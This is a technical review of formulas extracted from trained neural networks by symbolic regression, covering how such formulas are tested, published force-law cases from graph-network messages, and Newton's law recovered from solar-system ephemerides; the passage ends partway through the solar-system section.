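# Formulas extracted from trained neural networks: the published cases and how each was checked

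## What an extracted formula claims, and which tests bear on it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The trained network may predict the path of a planet or the sum of two numbers very accurately, but a reader learns almost nothing from its weights, which can number in the billions. Some researchers have therefore fitted a short algebraic formula to something inside a trained network and offered it as the law the network learned. Examples include formulas for forces between bodies, the density of dark matter and the arithmetic of remainders. This practice overlaps with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys that field.

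An extracted formula may match the numbers the researchers recorded without being what the network computes. It may also describe the network correctly but not be a law of nature. Judging which has happened requires some knowledge of neural networks and of the programs that search for formulas.

### Networks and what one can record from them

A network processes numbers in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes on the results. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and anyone with a copy of the network can record them. A component is any part of a network whose inputs and outputs can be recorded, such as a layer or a single connection.

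Training starts from random weights. It then repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer on some examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A number called the seed fixes the random start, so runs with different seeds generally produce different networks even when the examples are the same. Because a network can memorise its examples, researchers keep some data out of training and score the network on this held-out data.

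Some of these networks are transformers, the design used in current language models. A transformer turns each item of a sequence, such as a word or a digit, into a list of numbers. Its layers then combine attention, which mixes information between positions, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary network that processes each position separately.

### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form such as y = ax + b and finds the best values of a and b. Symbolic regression also searches for the form, looking for a short expression that fits the data. This is harder because no continuous path leads from a plus sign to a times sign, so the gradient methods that train networks cannot be used to choose the operators, as Desmond (2025) points out in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*.

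Most programs instead use a genetic search, loosely modelled on natural selection. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes the search in PySR, a free program used in much of the work on networks. PySR stores each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and constants and variables at the tips. By default, a formula's complexity is the number of nodes in its tree, so ax + b has complexity 5.

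The search begins with a population of random small formulas. The program draws a handful of them, compares their errors (with an adjustment for length), and usually picks the best. It copies the winner and changes the copy at random, for example by turning a plus into a times, shifting a constant, or adding or removing a subexpression. Sometimes it swaps subexpressions between two winners instead. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population. After many rounds, the program simplifies the algebra, tunes the constants with a standard optimiser, and starts again. Other populations evolve in parallel, and the populations exchange formulas.

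A search like PySR's returns a list of formulas, the most accurate it found at each level of complexity. To choose one, PySR usually applies a selection score that favours a large drop in error for a small increase in length. Desmond objects that such rules have no rigorous justification and can radically change which formula is chosen, and that the definition of complexity is itself largely arbitrary. Cranmer largely accepts that the definition is arbitrary but treats this as an advantage. Users can set their own complexity weight for each operator, on the grounds that the simplest formula is the one its readers find easiest to interpret.

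The main reason to fit a formula to a network when the original data are available is to reduce the computation the search needs. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) considers a quantity that depends on one unknown function applied to the sum of another function's values. If each function has N candidates, a search on the raw data has to cover N² combinations. If a network computes the two functions in separate components, each function can be searched for separately, for a total of 2N candidates.

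### How large the space is, and why chance fits happen

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) notes that M symbols can form M^L strings of length L. For eight symbols and length ten, that is 8^10, a little over a billion. Most of these strings are not valid formulas, for example because a plus sign has nothing to add. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) generated every valid formula up to complexity 10 from eight symbols: one variable, an adjustable constant, the reciprocal, the four operations of arithmetic and powers. This produced 5.2 million formulas, or 134,234 after merging those that differ only in how they are written.

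If each of the 134,234 formulas were an independent random guess at 17 yes-or-no observations, on average about one would get all 17 right by luck, because there are 2^17, or 131,072, possible sets of answers. Real formulas and data don't fit these assumptions, but it is still true that the more expressions a search tries, the weaker the evidence from a good match on a small sample.

Constants make it worse, since each can take any real value. A polynomial of degree N − 1 passes exactly through any N points with different x-values, and this is the familiar reason for preferring short formulas. Shortness is weaker protection than it looks, though. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives the formula

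f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α),

where x numbers the data points 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the whole number τ sets the precision. With a suitable α it reproduces any list of values between 0 and 1, including drawings of animals and a recording of a voice. The trick is that α contains the whole dataset in its digits. For 1,000 points at eight binary digits each, α needs about 2,400 decimal places, and the formula predicts nothing about point 1,001.

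A fairer measure is description length, which Bartlett and colleagues use to rank formulas. It is the information needed to write down the operators, the constants to the required precision, and the remaining errors. Boué's formula gains nothing by this measure, because the digits of α are as long as the data they replace.

A search may also return a list that omits the true formula, even when that formula is short and the data are noiseless. Desmond reports a test on 100,000 noiseless points from the normal distribution's bell curve, a formula of complexity 7. Only two of six programs recovered it, one of them in a needlessly long form, and PySR was among the four that did not. Desmond co-developed the program that did best, and one dataset is weak evidence for ranking the programs.

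### Four claims

People who publish an extracted formula may mean any of four things by it, and papers often slide from one to the next.

| Claim | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The formula fits the recorded values | Fit on values held out from the search; a check or proof over all inputs where these are finite |
| The network computes it | Ablation and replacement, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs |
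| It holds for the world behind the data | Recovery of a known answer; new measurements under unfamiliar conditions |
| Another training run or search would find it | Repeats with new seeds and new samples |

For the fit, the usual measure is variance explained, R². If y stands for the recorded values, ȳ for their mean and f for the formula's values, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − f)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

A perfect formula scores 1, and a formula that does only as well as the constant ȳ scores 0. The score is most informative on values the search never used, but even then it applies only to the range those values came from. If there are finitely many possible inputs, as in modular addition, an exhaustive computation or a formal proof can cover them all.

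### What the network computes

A formula can have a high R² and still omit everything the network uses from the component it describes. Suppose a network classifies whole numbers n from 0 to 99 as odd or even. One component outputs n for even numbers and n + 0.5 for odd ones. The next layer, which also receives n by another route, subtracts n from this output and classifies the number as odd if the result is more than 0.25. A researcher searches for a formula that fits the component's recorded outputs and gets n + 0.25. Its R² is above 0.9999, and it fits held-out numbers equally well. But if the formula replaces the component, subtracting n always leaves 0.25, so the network classifies every number as even and is right half the time. The R² is high because n accounts for almost all the variation in the component's outputs, but the network's answer depends on the 0.5 added for odd numbers.

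Substituting a formula in this way is a replacement test. Tan and colleagues have built software for this test. It records a component's inputs and outputs, fits formulas to them, swaps one in, and runs the rest of the network as before. It can also continue training the rest of the network around the formula. This may produce a useful hybrid, but it weakens the test because the other weights can adjust to make up for the formula's errors. A score taken before retraining is better evidence of what the original component did.

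The replacement also needs a baseline, which ablation supplies. Ablation removes part of a network's computation to see what depends on it, most simply by setting a component's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 study of language-model circuits, warns that zero is an arbitrary value and not necessarily neutral, and lists alternatives such as the component's average output or its output on a different input. If the network works nearly as well with the component ablated, it will probably work with a poor formula too, so a successful replacement shows little about whether the formula is right. In the odd-and-even example, substituting the component's average output, 49.75, also brings the network down to 50 per cent, so the component matters and the formula does no better than a constant.

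Ablation can also lead to the opposite error, making a component look unimportant when the network normally relies on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, notes that redundant pathways sometimes compensate for the missing part.

Both tests should include kinds of input that were left out of the training and the fitting. Without such an out-of-distribution test, a simplified stand-in can look much more faithful to the network than it is. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match brackets in long nested sequences, then simplified the numbers that determine attention. On bracket patterns seen in training, reducing these numbers to four dimensions preserved nearly 100 per cent of the network's predictions. On new patterns,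 the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. A different simplification departed from the original in the opposite direction, doing slightly better on deeper nesting. These stand-ins were not formulas, but a formula can have the same problem.

Even if a formula passes all these tests, "the network computes it" can mean two things. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues distinguish them as functional and mechanistic interpretation in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025). In the functional sense, the formula gives the same outputs as the network for the same inputs. In the mechanistic sense, the network also arrives at those outputs by the steps the formula describes, which is much harder to establish.

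Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that many different explanations can fit the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exactly one of these two inputs is true", then enumerated the explanations that met the field's usual criteria. They found 85 subnetworks that did the whole task perfectly, each of which could be read as a set of logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. No network in their wider experiment had exactly one such reading. These are toy networks, and the number of explanations fell when one network had to learn several tasks at once. Still, a formula that passes a replacement test may have rivals that would pass it equally well, so somebody has to look for them.

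### What holds for the world

A formula that is claimed to describe nature has to be tested against data from nature. The easiest check uses a known answer: researchers generate data from a law they chose, train a network on it and see whether they can recover the law. This tests the method, so success gives only indirect support to a formula that nobody knew beforehand. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish verifying a concept one already has in mind from discovering a new one. The distinction matters here because a researcher who knows the law also knows which operators to allow and which of the candidate formulas to pick.

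Noise sets a limit that no method can get around. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, generated data from known formulas, added random errors and asked when some other formula became the shorter description of the data. With 100 points from one two-variable formula, this began to happen on some datasets once the errors had a standard deviation of about 0.6, and above 2 it happened on virtually all. For larger samples they estimate an upper limit on the noise of roughly

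s ≈ √( V·N / (2D + (k − 1)·ln N) ).

Here V is the variance of the true formula over the observed range, N is the number of points, k is the number of constants, and D is how much more information it takes to write the true formula's structure than a trivial one's. The limit rises with more data and falls with a more complicated law. In the hopeless region, the best-scoring wrong formula still predicts new points about as well as the noise permits, so testing its predictions under the same conditions does not reveal that it is wrong.

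Real data can also leave open which formula is correct. When Bartlett and colleagues applied their exhaustive search to measurements of the universe's expansion, about 40 formulas described the data more concisely than the Friedmann equation, the standard one in cosmology. The Friedmann equation has theoretical support that the other formulas lack, so this result does not show that it is wrong, only that these measurements cannot single it out.

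New measurements from conditions outside the network's training range are the stronger test. This test differs from the out-of-distribution test of the previous claim, which compares the formula with the network's outputs. In those conditions the network may well depart from the law behind its data, and then no formula can match both the network and the law.

### What another run would find

The search and the network's starting weights are random, and the recorded values are a sample. A researcher can vary each of these separately. If new search seeds change the formula, the cause may be the search itself, or several formulas may fit about equally well. If only new training seeds change it, then different networks have probably learned different things, and the formula describes one network at most. Exhaustive search removes the randomness of the search, but according to Desmond, a full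 run at complexity 10 takes about 200 hours of processor time, and the time grows exponentially at higher complexities.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a useful control, which is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which the standard analysis of brain scans found apparently significant activity in a dead salmon that had been shown photographs of people. The paper lists several popular methods that return plausible explanations even for random networks, and warns that the risk of a spurious explanation grows with the number of candidates. Symbolic regression has a great many candidates, so this control matters for extracted formulas. If a formula turns up with a similar fit in an untrained copy of the component, it cannot be a result of training.

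Runs may agree only because they share a bias. In the odd-and-even example, a search restricted to short formulas in the four arithmetic operations would return n + 0.25, or something very close to it, every time.

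## Force laws read from graph-network messages

The best-known extracted formulas are laws of force. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated small groups of particles that attract or repel one another. They trained networks to predict how the particles accelerate, then fitted formulas to one component of each network. Because they had chosen the forces, they could check each formula against the correct one. The paper also applies the method to dark matter, for which the correct formula was unknown.

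### How a graph network predicts motion

The networks were graph networks, which are designed for data about objects and the relations between them. Here the objects were particles, and every particle interacted with every other. Each network had two trained parts, both small MLPs.

The message function takes the properties of two particles, a receiver and a sender, and returns a list of numbers called the message. The properties are position, velocity, mass and charge. The network applies this one function to every pair, then adds up the messages for each receiver, number by number. The node function takes the receiver's own properties and its summed message, and returns the receiver's acceleration. In symbols,

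eᵢⱼ = φᵉ(vᵢ, vⱼ) and aᵢ = φᵛ(vᵢ, Σⱼ eᵢⱼ),

where vᵢ stands for the properties of particle i, eᵢⱼ for the message it receives from particle j, aᵢ for its acceleration, and φᵉ and φᵛ for the message and node functions. Training adjusts both functions together to reduce the error in the accelerations. The training data never include the force between two particular particles.

Newton's mechanics has the same structure. A force acts between each pair of particles, and a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. A network could therefore do the task by computing the force in the message function and dividing by mass in the node function. It doesn't have to, because both functions can take almost any form and the messages can have many more components than a force. In *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an early version of the work, Cranmer,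 Xu and colleagues describe an alternative in which the message function copies the sender's properties and the node function works out the forces. They call this cheating, since it can predict well for the number of particles seen in training but break down when another particle is added.

### Why short messages should contain forces

Both papers argue that messages of the right length must contain the forces. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and leave mass aside. Take one receiver, and write φ for what the node function does to its summed message. With a single sender, the sum is just that sender's message e₁, and the output has to be its force f₁. With two senders, the output has to be the sum of two forces. So

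φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂).

A continuous function with this property is linear, so each of its outputs is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose each message has as many numbers as a force has components, two in a plane or three in space. Forces can point in any direction, so φ has to be invertible, and its inverse is also linear. Each number in a message is then a weighted sum of force components, such as 0.6fₓ + 1.4f_y. The weights are arbitrary because the node function can undo them.

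Cranmer and colleagues call this a rough explanation, and its conditions affect how to interpret the results. If the messages have more components than the forces, φ is still linear, so one can compute the force from the message, but not necessarily the message from the force, because the message can contain other information that φ ignores. Because φ may also differ from one receiver to another, a message may be the force multiplied by something that depends on the receiver's mass, even in a network that predicts perfectly.

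The 2020 experiments also used only systems of four or eight particles, rather than any number of them. When the number of senders n is fixed, every message can include the same extra constant b, because the node function can subtract nb from the sum of the messages. The formulas expected in the paper allow for such a constant.

In 2019, Cranmer and colleagues tested how graph networks perform when the number of particles changes. They trained networks with messages of various lengths on four or six bodies in three dimensions under an inverse-square force, then ran them on other numbers of bodies. With messages of more than three numbers, the error grew steeply as bodies were added. Networks with messages of two or three numbers performed much better. This is consistent with the idea that long messages let a network fit its training data without learning the force law. The experiment tested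 the networks out of distribution but did not test any formula.

The 2020 paper reports no comparable check of the force laws. Its test data came from the same kind of simulation as its training data, with a new random seed. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that the work had not shown robustness or generalisation on the simulated systems.

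### Accurate networks with unreadable messages

The simulations used six forces, each in two and three dimensions:

- a pull proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between two particles
- a pull proportional to 1/r²
- a 1/r² force between electric charges of +1 or −1
- a spring with a natural length of 1
- the same spring with damping
- a force that switches off below r = 2

Each dataset held 10,000 simulations of 1,000 time steps, with random masses and starting positions. To see how much the length of the messages matters, Cranmer and colleagues trained networks in four ways:

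- **Standard**: messages of 100 numbers, with no further constraint.
- **Bottleneck**: messages of two or three numbers, to match the dimension of the simulation.
- **L1**: messages of 100 numbers, with a penalty on their absolute size that pushes most of them towards zero.
- **KL**: the message function returns a mean and a spread for each of 100 numbers, and the network draws the message at random from these. A penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as a number departs from pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Numbers that the network has no use for therefore stay as noise.

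They then took the two or three message numbers that varied most (for KL, those with the largest penalty) and fitted each with a weighted sum of the true force components. The table gives the variance these fits explained. The word after each value shows whether a later formula search recovered the right law from the network's most significant message number.

| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
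|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, 2D | 0.016, no | 0.947, yes | 0.004, no | 0.185, no |
| Charge, 3D | 0.013, no | 0.980, yes | 0.002, no | 0.425, no |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.796, yes |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.332, yes |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004, no | 0.993, yes | 0.990, yes | 0.770, no |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002, no | 0.994, yes | 0.977, yes | 0.214, no |
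| Spring, 2D | 0.032, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.883, yes |
| Spring, 3D | 0.036, no | 0.995, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.214, yes |

The bottleneck networks' messages are almost exactly weighted sums of forces, as expected from the argument. The standard networks' messages are not, though their predictions are about as accurate. On the two-dimensional spring, the test error was 0.047 for the standard network and 0.046 for the bottleneck network, while the R² for fitting their messages with weighted sums of forces was 0.032 and 1.000, respectively.

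For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest test error of any network, 0.94, against 0.99 for the bottleneck and 1.2 for the standard network. Yet its R² was 0.002, and its largest message numbers revealed nothing about the force law, so good prediction doesn't guarantee that a law can be read from the messages. L1 also failed for charges in two dimensions, and the paper explains neither failure. It describes L1 as the method with the highest correlations, although the bottleneck's R² is at least as high in seven of the eight rows of the table.

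A network with an R² near zero may still contain the force. The test measures only how well two or three message numbers fit weighted sums of forces. By the argument above, if the network is accurate and its messages are long, it might be possible to calculate the force as a weighted sum of all 100 numbers. Cranmer and colleagues do not report that fit. It would be little help in finding a short formula anyway, since the search requires one number that is simple by itself.

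### Choosing a formula from the list

Cranmer and colleagues recorded the most significant message number for 5,000 pairs of particles and gave the values to Eureqa, a commercial program that searches for formulas with a genetic algorithm. The allowed operators were addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, exponentials, logarithms, comparisons and if-then-else. The network had received raw positions, but the search received the displacements Δx, Δy and Δz between the two particles and their distance r, along with the masses and charges. Physicists write force laws in these quantities, though the search was not given the form of the law.

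Eureqa returned the best formula at each complexity. Powers, exponentials, logarithms and conditionals counted triple. To pick one formula, the authors used the selection score, which they had already proposed in 2019:

score = ln(previous error / error) / (complexity − previous complexity).

"Previous" refers to the next simpler formula on the list, and the error is the mean absolute error (the 2019 version used the squared error). The rule selects the formula with the highest score.

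The paper prints the full list of candidate formulas for a bottleneck network trained on the two-dimensional 1/r² force. The x-component of this force is proportional to Δx/r³, because Δx/r gives the direction and 1/r² the strength. The correct formula therefore has the form m₂(aΔx + bΔy)/r³, possibly plus a constant, where m₂ is the sender's mass. The half of the list with the longer formulas is below, with scores calculated from the printed errors.

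| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −184Δy/r² | 913.8 | 0.255 |
| 12 | −142m₂Δy/r³ | 160.3 | 0.435 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 131.4 | 0.099 |
| 16 | (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 69.4 | 0.319 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 42.3 | 0.248 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.4 | 0.416 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.0 | 0.012 |

The formula of complexity 20 has both force components, each with the sender's mass, plus a small stray term. The formula of complexity 12 has only the y-component. The shorter formula scores slightly higher under the rule, 0.435 to 0.416, although its error is almost nine times as large.

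This failure is mild because the shorter formula still has the right dependence on mass and distance, so a reader would learn that the force follows an inverse-square law. The x-part it leaves out is also small, since the weights 154 and 20 mean that this number in the message measures the force along a line only about seven degrees from the y-axis. But the network does compute the x-part, and its loss would show up in a replacement test.

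The margin is also small enough that the way complexity is counted determines the choice of formula. If the step from complexity 8 to 12 had counted as five units instead of four, its score would have been 0.348 and the fuller formula would have been chosen. Desmond's complaint that the definition of complexity is arbitrary therefore matters in practice here.

The rule works well on the paper's other printed list, which is for the 1/r force. It selects (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r², which has both components and no extra terms. This formula scores 0.84, and the runner-up, which has only the x-component, scores 0.68.

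### Which laws came back

The search recovered the correct law from the bottleneck networks in all eight cases, the L1 networks in six, the KL networks in four and the standard networks in none. For this comparison the authors switched from Eureqa to PySR, because Eureqa does not let users fix the search settings and length. The table gives one result per network and no count of repeated trainings or searches, so it can't show how often a "yes" would become a "no" on another run.

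Some of the recovered formulas are convincing for reasons beyond their fit. For the two-dimensional spring under L1, Eureqa found

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025.

The search could have used different constants in the terms with and without the factor 1/r, but the constants nearly match. The expression is therefore very close to (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is the force of a spring with natural length 1 along one fixed direction. A chance fit would be unlikely to produce this match.

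The answers printed beside the formulas need checking as well. For the spring, the paper gives the expected form as a weighted sum of displacements times (r − 1), without the division by r that the simulated spring requires. The recovered formula is right and the printed expectation is wrong. For the force that switches off below r = 2, the main text describes a pull that grows as r², and the recovered formula,

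IF(r > 2, 0.15rΔy + 0.19rΔx, 0) − 0.038,

agrees with it. The appendix, however, lists an energy for this simulation whose slope grows as r − 1. If the appendix is right about what the authors simulated, this success is a failure. Recovering a known answer is a strong test only if the answer is certain, and this force is not among the eight cases in the table.

A NeurIPS reviewer noticed another gap. For the 1/r² force in three dimensions, the bottleneck network yielded

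(0.021Δx·m₂ − 0.077Δy·m₂)/r³,

and the expected form printed next to it includes a Δz term that the formula lacks. The reviewer found it hard to tell whether such formulas counted as correct and asked for a table of all the experiments with a plain yes or no, which the published paper has. The missing term may be harmless. The weights are arbitrary, so this message number may have had almost no z-component, or the selection rule may have dropped a small one, as it dropped Δx in the worked example. A network for three-dimensional forces needs three message numbers, and the paper prints a formula for only one of them. The other two would have shown where the z-component went.

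The receiver's mass m₁ is missing too. The simulated 1/r and 1/r² forces are proportional to m₁m₂, but the formulas contain only m₂. Tan and colleagues, who found the same thing when they repeated the experiment, point out that the message function can just as well compute accelerations. Dividing the force on the receiver by m₁ gives its acceleration and cancels m₁ from the formula, so the node function doesn't need to divide by it. In the spring networks, a message without m₁ is a true force, because a spring's force doesn't depend on mass, and the node function has to divide it by m₁. Someone who didn't already know the laws would have to examine the node function as well as the message formula to tell these cases apart.

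The paper is open about its failures and prints two of them. From a standard network trained on the 1/r force in three dimensions, Eureqa extracted

(0.041 + m₂·IF(Δz > 0, 0.021, 0.067))/r.

This formula contains the sender's mass and a 1/r, but its value jumps when the sender crosses from one side of the receiver to the other, so a physicist would soon reject it. The other failure is more dangerous because it resembles a real force law. From a KL network trained on the three-dimensional spring, the search returned 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz. This is the force of a spring with no natural length, which always pulls, whereas the simulated spring pushes when its ends are closer than 1. The two laws grow more alike with distance, so they would be hard to tell apart in a dataset with few close pairs.

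The table of successes lists that same case, the three-dimensional spring under KL, as a "yes". The printed failure came from Eureqa and the table from PySR. The authors state that the two programs gave equivalent results on equations this simple, given enough time, but do not explain the contradiction. The searches may have differed in length or used different trained networks or samples. The R² between messages and forces was 0.214, so this network was a poor candidate for extracting a force law in any case. The 1/r² network in the same column had the same R² and counts as a failure. Part of the explanation may be that R² covers three message numbers while the search used one. At least for the KL networks, then, neither a "yes" nor a "no" should carry much weight.

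### The control on raw data, and a version with energies

Was the network needed at all? To find out, Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa directly on the simulation data, with the properties of every particle as inputs. For the horizontal acceleration of particle 2 among six particles under a 1/r² force, one of its answers was

0.426/(367y₄ − 1470) + 2.88×10⁵x₁/(2.08×10³y₄ + 446y₄²) − 5.98×10⁻⁵x₆ − 109x₁,

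where the subscripts number the particles. It fitted poorly even though the search had converged. It also makes no physical sense, as the acceleration of particle 2 doesn't depend on where particle 2 is.

The control shows that a plain search fails on this problem, as expected with so many variables. It is less clear that a neural network is the only remedy. The graph network had built-in assumptions that forces act between pairs, that every pair obeys the same law, and that the effects add. The raw search had none of these and, by the paper's description, also lacked the prepared displacements and distances. A search with the sum over pairs built in would have been a fairer comparison. One NeurIPS reviewer asked for a comparison with an earlier program that also uses neural networks to break a problem into smaller ones, and thought such methods could find the force laws. The paper reports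 neither that comparison nor a search on the messages of an untrained network. The standard networks partly make up for the missing untrained control, because the same search on their messages never yielded the right law. This shows that the search does not produce force laws from just any message function.

The paper's other variant replaces forces with energies. In the Hamiltonian form of mechanics, a single quantity, the total energy, determines the motion, because its slopes with respect to the positions and momenta give their rates of change. The authors built a network whose energy is a sum of one term per particle and one term per pair. The pair term is a single number, so the bottleneck is part of the design. For charged particles, the search on this term gave

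0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂.

Only the part with r affects the motion, because the rest doesn't depend on position. That part has the right form, q₁q₂/r. The authors accept any constant in front of it, although the constant in the simulated energy is 1. They write that the method can extract energies for all their problems, but this is the only formula they print.

They also note that they could not check the pair term with a linear fit, as they had with the messages, because the network can add any function of the masses and charges to it without changing the motion. They relied on the formula search instead, so the formula is the only evidence that the network had learned the right energy. These additions do not affect the slopes of the pair term, so they could have compared the slopes with the true forces. The energy network's prediction error was far lower than the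 L1 network's on the three-dimensional spring (0.010 against 0.090) and far higher on charges (3.5 against 0.94).

### The 2026 repeat

Tan and colleagues repeated the force experiments in two dimensions with four particles and four forces: charge, 1/r, 1/r² and spring. Miles Cranmer, who led the original work, is a co-author, and the simulations came from the original code, so the repeat is not fully independent. They searched for formulas in two message numbers per network instead of one, which gives eight results for each way of training.

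The paper also adds a fifth way of training, called pruning. The messages start with 100 components. At intervals during training, the procedure measures how much each component varies over a sample of 10,240 data points and permanently sets the least variable ones to zero. Pruning ends about two thirds of the way through training. The paper presents this as an improvement on the bottleneck because the user does not have to know the dimension of the system beforehand. But pruning, as described, continues until the number of remaining components matches that dimension, and the paper gives no rule by which the procedure would find that number. For an unknown system, someone would still have to decide when to stop.

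Bottleneck and pruning each recovered the correct form in all eight cases, L1 in six, and the standard and KL networks in four each. This confirms the reliable result from 2020 that force laws can be extracted when the messages have as many components as the forces.

The weaker results did not replicate as well. The two-dimensional KL networks yielded the 1/r law but not the 1/r² law in 2020, whereas in 2026 they yielded the 1/r² law twice and never the 1/r law. The standard networks, which had failed in every case in 2020, now produced the right form for both message numbers on the spring. The two studies differ in network depth, training length and search settings, any of which could explain the different results, as could chance.

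A "yes" in the newer table also covers several degrees of success, which the authors mark in footnotes. For the standard spring network, both formulas contain only Δy, so half the force is missing from the numbers they examined. For charges under pruning, one of the successful formulas is

q₁q₂(Δx − 0.033)/((r + 0.036)r²) + 0.086,

with no Δy and a small constant added to one of the distances. For 1/r² under L1, a formula with Δx + Δy + 0.435 in place of a weighted sum of displacements also counts. These are reasonable judgements when one knows the law and wants to see whether its outline is present. A researcher with an unknown law would have no way of knowing that 0.036 is an error and the power of r is not.

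The KL spring network predicted very badly, yet both of its message formulas had the form of the spring law. Its mean test error was 7.29, compared with 0.16 for the bottleneck network. According to the variance that Tan and colleagues list for this dataset, the accelerations have a standard deviation of about 7.5, and a network that always predicted the average acceleration would have had a mean error no larger than that. The L1 network for charges had the opposite result, with accurate predictions but unreadable messages. Since accuracy and readability can each occur without the other, a study has to report them separately.

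The software's own tutorial, SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, happens to show the selection of a wrong formula in detail. It trains a bottleneck network on the two-dimensional spring, with shorter training and a much shorter search than in the paper (200 rounds instead of 7,000). For the second message number, the final list includes the correct law at complexity 12:

1.46(Δy − 0.69Δx)(0.996 − 1/r).

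The program instead reports this formula, of complexity 21, as the best:

(Δy − 0.69Δx)(1/(r + 0.115) − 0.062m₁ + 0.661)·log r.

The formula with the logarithm has less than half the error of the correct law, 0.028 against 0.066. Part of the gain may be real, since a particular network's message can depend slightly on the receiver's mass, as the argument about φ allows. The logarithm is spurious, but it passes through zero at r = 1, where the spring changes from pushing to pulling, and it approximates the spring force well over ordinary distances.

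The reported formula has a score of 0.24, lower than the correct law's 0.44. By default, PySR considers only formulas whose error is within 1.5 times the lowest on the list, which excludes the correct law. Without this limit, PySR would still have selected a different wrong formula, 0.33r(Δy − 0.68Δx), which has complexity 9 and the highest score, 0.53.

That score was 0.27 for most of the search, and late in the run the correct law had the highest score. Then the program found a formula of complexity 8 that was virtually identical to the one of complexity 7, except that it wrote the constant 0.61 as 1/1.64. The new formula was useless, but it became the "previous" formula for complexity 9. The same drop in error now came with one added unit of complexity instead of two, so the score doubled. Because a formula's score depends on which formulas of similar complexity the search happens to have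 found, it is worth asking an author for the whole list and not only the selected formula.

Testing at new distances would have shown that the logarithmic formula was wrong. For a receiver of mass 1, the two formulas differ by about 2 per cent at r = 2 and 4 per cent at r = 3. At r = 20 the logarithmic one is 40 per cent too large, and the gap keeps growing because log r rises without limit while 0.996 − 1/r levels off.

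## Newton's law from solar-system data with unknown masses

Cranmer and colleagues gave their networks the mass of every simulated particle. Astronomers have to infer a planet's mass from how it moves other bodies, so Lemos and colleagues tried the harder task of working without known masses. They trained a graph network on the motions of the Sun, planets and larger moons without supplying any masses, then searched for a formula that fitted its message function. The search returned Newton's law of gravitation, under which two bodies attract each other with a force GM₁M₂/r², where M₁ and M₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

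### The data

The data came from HORIZONS, an online NASA service that lists the positions and velocities of bodies in the solar system. They covered 31 bodies: the Sun, the eight planets and 22 moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms. The entries were 30 minutes apart and ran from January 1980 to January 2013. The first 30 years, about the time Saturn takes to orbit the Sun, were used for training and the last three for validation.

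The HORIZONS tables contain ephemerides, or computed positions, although the paper presents this as a success on real data. Astronomers fit equations of motion, which already include gravity, to measurements from telescopes, radar and spacecraft, and then calculate where each body was at any given time. The law that the search returned had therefore already been used to make the data. The tables match the measurements so closely that this hardly weakens the case for gravity, but it does make the test easier than one on raw observations, which have gaps and errors, and closer to a simulation with a known answer. A success on real data would be unusual. Jespersen (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, found that outside instrumentation only one article in six applies graph networks to anything but simulations.

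### What the authors built in

For each pair of bodies, the message function receives the displacement between them and two adjustable numbers, one per body. It returns a force with three components. The network adds up the forces on each body and divides by that body's number to get its acceleration:

aᵢ = (1/vᵢ) Σⱼ F(vᵢ, vⱼ, rᵢⱼ).

This division replaces the node function in the earlier networks. Training adjusts each body's v along with the weights, except for the Sun's, which is fixed at 1 because orbits determine only relative masses. Each v is meant to end up as the body's mass relative to the Sun's.

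| Assumption | Effect on the laws the method can find |
|---|---|
| Forces act between pairs and add up | Excludes forces that depend on three bodies at once |
| One number per body | Excludes laws that need a charge as well as a mass |
| Acceleration is force divided by v (Newton's second law) | Makes v a measure of inertia |
| The force of i on j is the reverse of the force of j on i (Newton's third law) | Excludes one-sided forces |
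| Only displacements enter the message function | Excludes drag, magnetism and fields from outside the system |
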